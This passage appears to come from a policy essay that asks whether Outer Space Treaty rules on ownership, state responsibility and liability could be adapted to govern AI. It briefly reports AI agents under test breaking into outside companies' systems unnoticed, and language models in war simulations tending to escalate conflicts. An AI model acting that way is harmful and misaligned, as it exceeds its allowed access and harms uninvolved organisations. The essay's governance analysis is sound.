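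Political support for the idea already exists. Kuramitsu reports that a 2024 American security memorandum required a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither step is a treaty. AI that only advises human decision-makers is a harder problem. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American programme that uses AI to speed up commanders' decisions and is intended to include nuclear command and communications. They also cite simulations in which five language models, playing national leaders, all tended to escalate conflicts. A president with a few minutes to act on an AI system's warning would still make the decision, but perhaps only formally.

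Harding compares autonomous weapons with the space treaty, according to the Morning Star, but they fit its model much less well. At a machine-learning conference in 2024, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argued that too many of these weapons already exist, and that they are too useful, for a full ban to win support. They proposed limits on use and on the degree of autonomy instead. It is also hard to draw a line between autonomous weapons and those under human control. A reader of Aguirre's post objected that a rule requiring human approval might mean only that someone in an office presses "confirm" every time.

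Aguirre's case is strongest for small drones that kill people. He estimated that they could cost about $400 per death, so a force able to kill 100,000 people would cost $40 million and might fit in a shipping container. He therefore classes them as weapons of mass destruction, which would bring them closer to the weapons Article IV covers. A ban on all small armed drones would be easier to verify than a ban on their software. But both sides in Ukraine now rely on such drones, so the best time for that ban has probably passed.

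The UN talks on autonomous weapons are held under a convention on conventional weapons, whose members decide by consensus. The members failed to agree on a ban in 2021, as Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021) reported. States later gave a group of experts until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to work out the elements of an agreement. New Space Economy's *Slaughterbots and Space Services* notes that there is still no binding international treaty.

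Supporters of a ban could leave the forum, as campaigners against landmines did in the 1990s. They secured a treaty with 122 signatures in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Scharre and Lamberth credit that treaty with removing more than 53 million mines from arsenals, so a ban without the great powers can still do some good, though it would not stop an arms race among them.

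A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would share one advantage with the space treaty, because no army would have to give up something it already relies on. The other conditions are less favourable. States are reluctant to renounce a capability whose value they do not know, and superintelligence could be worth more than any weapon. They also tend to underestimate horrors they have not seen. Scharre and Lamberth note that people did not fully grasp the effects of gas and nuclear weapons until someone used them.

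Verification looks more promising for leading AI models than for most military software. Lamberth and Scharre argue that controls on chips could work even if some chips got through, because training a leading model takes a great many of them. But the computing power needed to reach a given standard in image recognition halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If that pattern held more widely, a fixed limit on computing power would soon be too high. Controls would also have to take effect before training finished, because a finished model is easy to copy and needs much less computing power to run than to train.

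Enforcement may be a larger obstacle than detection. Scharre and Lamberth argue that fear of rivals responding in kind does far more than law to keep states to their promises. This deterrent worked for orbital weapons because either superpower could have answered the other's violation with one of its own. But a state that secretly built superintelligence might gain such a large lead that its rivals could no longer respond.

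## Could its rules on ownership and private companies be copied for AI?

Article II of the treaty bars states from appropriating any part of outer space. This rule took nothing from anyone, because space lies outside every state's territory. But chips, data centres and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are inside states and mostly belong to companies. A literal copy of Article II would take them from their owners, and no government with a large AI industry would agree to that.

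AI is also a different kind of resource. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines a common-pool resource as one that is hard to keep people out of and that each user partly uses up. Ice on the Moon and positions in the geostationary orbit roughly fit this definition. Model weights don't, since a developer can keep them secret and a copy takes nothing from the original. Chips are scarce, but their owners can easily keep others from using them. So the usual argument for treating something as a commons, that people will otherwise exhaust it, is weak for AI. A better reason for an ownership rule is that one state might gain too much power from AI, or most countries might gain too little.

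### Forbidding exclusive control

The nearest equivalent to non-appropriation would be a rule that no state may have exclusive control of superintelligence. The Asilomar principles, which AI researchers drew up in 2017, contain an ethical version of this rule. *AI for the Common Good?!* (2018) reproduces the principle that superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

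*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes much further. Article I of its draft text bars every party from developing superintelligence, even if it would share the result. Article II was attractive in 1967 because each superpower gave up owning the Moon but kept the right to go there, and a full ban on development removes that attraction. A ban on exclusive control alone would still let countries develop superintelligence, but governments would have to decide how much sharing was enough. A laboratory run by two close allies might still look exclusive to everyone else. *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists several proposals for a joint international laboratory, which such a rule could at least use as a definite reference point.

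A bigger problem is that a state can control an AI system even if no other state recognises its ownership. Colombia's claim to part of the geostationary orbit has little effect because other governments reject it and go on using the orbit. If a state held the weights and chips of a superintelligence, it would keep control whether or not other governments recognised its claim. A rule against national ownership would therefore have to take effect before anyone built the system, so it would need the same verification as a weapons ban.

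### Sharing the benefits

Article I of the treaty, which calls the exploration and use of space the "province of all mankind", suggests a duty to share. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) defend such a duty in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, arguing that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. One of their five arguments is that every invention draws on knowledge that people all over the world built up over centuries. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people who passively receive a public good owe nothing for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies are not passive, because they use public knowledge on an industrial scale to train commercial systems. This reply seems right, but it does not establish how much the companies owe, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave open how the companies should meet that obligation.

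Sharing AI could also make countries more willing to join a treaty. ICT4Peace (2026) proposes a treaty with a few binding rules on extreme risks, and thinks few countries would join unless it also gave them access to AI. It suggests helping them adapt open models and pool computing power. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) also proposes a framework for access to AI infrastructure. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) considers ways to share the income from AI, including royalties, taxes withheld where the income arises and internationally governed funds, but does not choose between them.

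Nobody appears to have drafted a treaty clause that declares AI the common heritage of mankind or gives each country a fixed share of the profits. Governments might avoid such a clause, just as the spacefaring powers stayed out of the Moon Agreement even though nobody could yet mine the Moon. The leading countries would probably promise access to AI services more readily, because it costs them less and can win their companies customers.

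### How governments have read Article II since

A short rule on ownership can become disputed once it matters commercially, as space mining shows. Article II forbids appropriating the Moon but does not mention resources extracted from it. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own and sell resources they extract in space. The same law disclaims American sovereignty over celestial bodies, so in the American view it complies with the treaty. Luxembourg passed its own such law in 2017.

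Luxembourg's State Council, which advises on bills, doubted this reasoning, according to Badreddine's *Space Resource Exploitation* (2025). Supporters of mining had pointed to American law, which lets a miner own minerals without owning the land. The Council replied that in those cases a state has sovereignty over the land being mined and can grant that right. No state is sovereign in space, so it was unclear who could grant it there, and the Council concluded that the treaty had not settled the question. O'Brien takes a stricter view in *Is outer space a de jure common-pool resource?*, arguing that keeping others away from a resource is itself appropriation and that Article VI extends the treaty's ban on appropriation to companies.

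The governments that want mining have mostly gone ahead without an agreed answer. *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities* (Riordan, Machoň and Kozák Csajková, 2026) traces the sequence. An American executive order of April 2020 rejected the idea that space is a global commons. That October, the United States and its partners announced the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles for exploring the Moon that treat extraction as compatible with the treaty. Belgium had put mining on the UN Legal Subcommittee's agenda in 2017, but some delegations thought existing law was enough and feared that a working group would hinder innovation. The subcommittee did not set one up until 2021, six years after the American law.

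Under a similar AI clause, a government might agree that no state may own superintelligence but maintain that its companies own everything the system invents, just as the United States accepts that no country can own the Moon but lets its companies own the minerals they extract there. To prevent this, the clause would have to cover the system's output and profits explicitly, and the leading countries would be most reluctant to sign that part.

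### Article VI, sentence by sentence

Article VI may be more useful for AI, because it deals with companies without taking away their property. *The Origins of Authorisation* (von der Dunk, 2011) traces it to a dispute between the Soviet Union, which wanted to keep private companies out of space, and the United States, which wanted to leave the possibility open. They compromised in the UN declaration of 1963, which let companies operate in space if a state took responsibility for them. Article VI repeats that passage almost word for word.

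The United States gave up little in the compromise, because it did not expect private spaceflight soon and had set up a government-driven monopoly for satellite communications. *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (2025), a Völkerrechtsblog post by the law professor Jack Wright Nelson, notes that the American draft had no comparable article. The American delegate accepted the Soviet text after one small change, from "bodies corporate" to "entities".

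The first of the article's three sentences makes states responsible for both public and private "national activities" in space, and requires them to ensure that those activities conform to the treaty. This departs sharply from the general law of state responsibility, which McGill University's *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space*, a commentary by the space lawyer Stefan-Michael Wedenig, summarises. Under the general law, a state is responsible for its own organs, for bodies that exercise governmental authority and for people acting under its instructions or control. It is not usually responsible for a private company, though it may owe due diligence, meaning reasonable efforts to prevent harm. If it fails in that duty, it is responsible for its own omission, not for what the company did.

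Lawyers disagree about how far Article VI changes this, because the treaty does not define "national activities". The usual reading, which Stotler (2025) traces to the jurist Bin Cheng, attributes private activities to the state. States generally apply the phrase to anything done from their territory or by their nationals. Two writers discussed by Nelson think it covers only activities that general law would attribute to the state anyway. On their reading, purely private missions might not have to comply with the treaty. Nelson doubts that this would matter much in practice, since a state cannot lawfully authorise a company to do what the treaty forbids the state to do. An AI treaty could avoid this dispute by expressly naming private activities.

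Attributing companies' actions to states has side effects that drafters of an AI treaty would need to consider. In general, a neutral country does not lose its neutrality when one of its companies sells services to a country at war. Gutzman argues that it might in space, because Article VI attributes the company's actions to the state. Under a similar rule for AI, an American developer whose models helped one side in a foreign war could create the same problem for the United States. Nelson describes the legal scholar M. J. Durkee's theory that companies can help make space law. If a company openly acts on its own reading of a rule and its government stays silent, others may take that reading as the government's. In an AI treaty, this could add to the considerable influence AI companies already have.

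The second sentence covers authorisation and continuing supervision. Cesari, Hobe and Mosteshar explain in *Responsibility in Space Law* that the licences governments issue under it often carry technical, financial or administrative conditions. An AI version would presumably require a licence to train or release a frontier model, and monitoring for as long as anyone used it. The drafters of 1967 assumed that governments would understand the technology better than companies did. In *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law* (2025), von der Dunk questions whether this is still true now that private space companies attract so many of the best people. The same doubt applies to AI, where companies now build nearly all the leading models, as *Silicon Sovereigns* notes.

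The third sentence of Article VI makes an international organisation responsible for complying with the treaty, along with those of its member states that are parties to it. This rule would suit a joint AI laboratory well, since no government could avoid responsibility by acting through the laboratory.

### Paying for damage

A state can be liable under Article VII without having broken the law, whereas responsibility under Article VI requires a breach. Under the 1972 *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*, a launching state is liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft whether or not it was at fault, but it is liable for damage to another country's satellite in space only if it was at fault.

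According to von der Dunk, the rule is stricter on Earth because governments regarded spaceflight as close to an ultra-hazardous activity, and because victims might lack the technology to find out what had gone wrong. Both reasons apply fairly well to advanced AI. A company whose systems an AI agent has damaged usually cannot inspect the model or the developer's records. The distinction between ground and space also has a rough equivalent, since absolute liability could protect the public and a fault rule could apply between AI developers, who understand the risks and have chosen to take them.

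The victim's state presents the claim to the launching state through diplomatic channels, normally within a year, and the victim need not go to court first. If the two states cannot settle within a year, either can demand a three-member commission, but its decision is binding only if both have agreed to be bound. Most national space laws then let the launching state recover the money from its own operator.

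### An AI agent breaks into a foreign company

The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that AI agents being tested at several laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026. Suppose an American laboratory's agent had done this to a company in France.

Under general law the United States would probably owe France nothing for the break-in, because the laboratory is private and was not acting on government instructions. France would have to show that the United States had failed in a duty of its own, which would be difficult for the first such incident and easier for later ones, once the government knew of the danger. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that human rights law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. Even if they are right, a break-in at one company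 is far less serious than that. The French company could sue the laboratory, but it would first have to establish which country's courts and laws applied.

The answer changes if a government runs the test. Anthropic mentions a separate incident that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported from its own testing of an Anthropic model. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) points out that a state's organs act for the state whatever software they use. If a test by the institute broke into a French company's systems, France could hold Britain directly responsible for any breach of international law.

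If an American laboratory's AI agent broke into computers in France during a test, an AI version of Article VI would make the United States responsible. The treaty would need a rule against such break-ins, such as a duty to keep systems under test out of other people's computers. France would then have to prove only that the laboratory's agent had broken the rule, not that American officials had been careless. The United States would owe reparation, and it would also have breached the treaty if it had never licensed or supervised the tests.

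Under an AI version of Article VII, France could claim compensation even if the laboratory had followed every rule. The amount would depend on the definition of damage. The 1972 convention covers death, injury, harm to health and loss of or damage to property. Stolen data and the cost of investigating a break-in do not clearly fit, and these may be most of what the company lost. The convention's time limit would work better, because a state that did not know of the damage has a year to claim from when it found out, or reasonably should have. None of the organisations affected in Anthropic's cases had noticed the intrusion, according to The Record. An American victim would get nothing under the convention, since it excludes the launching state's own nationals.

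### Are AI models enough like satellites?

The space rules depend on governments knowing who launched what. According to Nelson, a rocket took off about every 28 hours in 2025. Launches are easy to see and take place at known sites, usually under a licence. Training a frontier model resembles a launch in some ways, since few companies can do it and it needs many chips. But a satellite remains one object, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them, modify them and run them in another country.

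*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a firm in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local firm is fairly clearly responsible, but the law on the American developer is unsettled. If the launching-state rule were copied for AI, the United States would be liable indefinitely for whatever anyone did with the model, just as a launching state stays liable after a satellite is sold. The United States would then have a strong reason to forbid the release of open models, which are one of the main ways of sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries.

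Space lawyers have discussed whether a state is responsible for software that its companies write for other countries' spacecraft. Wedenig argues that it should be, because only that state can authorise and supervise the developer. Wedenig and Nelson (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space*, likewise find Article VI open enough to allow this reading. Wedenig's argument relies on the software being made specifically for space, which general-purpose models are not, and he limits it to narrow AI, which solves one kind of problem. He also acknowledges that one engineering team may work in several countries, which could make several states responsible.

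His point about supervision is still a useful guide for AI. The developer's state is best placed to control training, testing and the decision to release a model. After an open release, that state can do little, but the state where someone runs the model can still act. An AI treaty could divide responsibility this way. It would cover the break-ins of 2026, because the laboratories still controlled their agents.

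In *Time to Treat Hackers Like Satellites* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, proposes applying the space rules to hacking. He complains that governments tolerate criminal and "patriotic" hackers and then deny any connection with them. He would make states responsible for harmful operations launched from their territory, whoever carried them out. He says this would remove the need to rely on due diligence. But he would also ask whether the state had authorised or supervised the activity or made real efforts to prevent it, which is close to a due diligence test.

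White admits that liability is hard to establish even in space, and cites two cases. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million, and Orbital Radar's *Liability Convention* describes this as the only claim ever made under the convention. In 2009 a defunct Russian satellite, Cosmos 2251, collided with the American commercial satellite Iridium 33. Both satellites' owners were known, but a claim would have required proof of fault, and neither country made one. Hackers would be harder to hold liable because they hide their location. AI laboratories are easier to identify, although outsiders may learn of an accident only if the laboratory reports it.

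Governments could also make companies liable instead of countries. A model bill that the Future of Life Institute (2026) wrote for American states would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and rules out the defence that a model acted on its own. Holding companies liable is simpler than holding countries liable, and it puts the cost on those who can reduce the risk. But foreign victims would depend on American courts, and a company might not have enough money to pay for a catastrophe.

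State liability would help with both problems, but the United States and China would pay most of the cost because they have most of the frontier developers. The superpowers accepted a similar burden in 1972, when each could also expect to be harmed by the other's accidents and the damage from one falling satellite was limited. The damage from the worst AI accidents might not be. Tran considers pooled compensation funds and the system used for nuclear power, where private insurance pays up to a ceiling and the state sometimes covers losses above it. She doubts that rivals racing to develop AI would agree on either.
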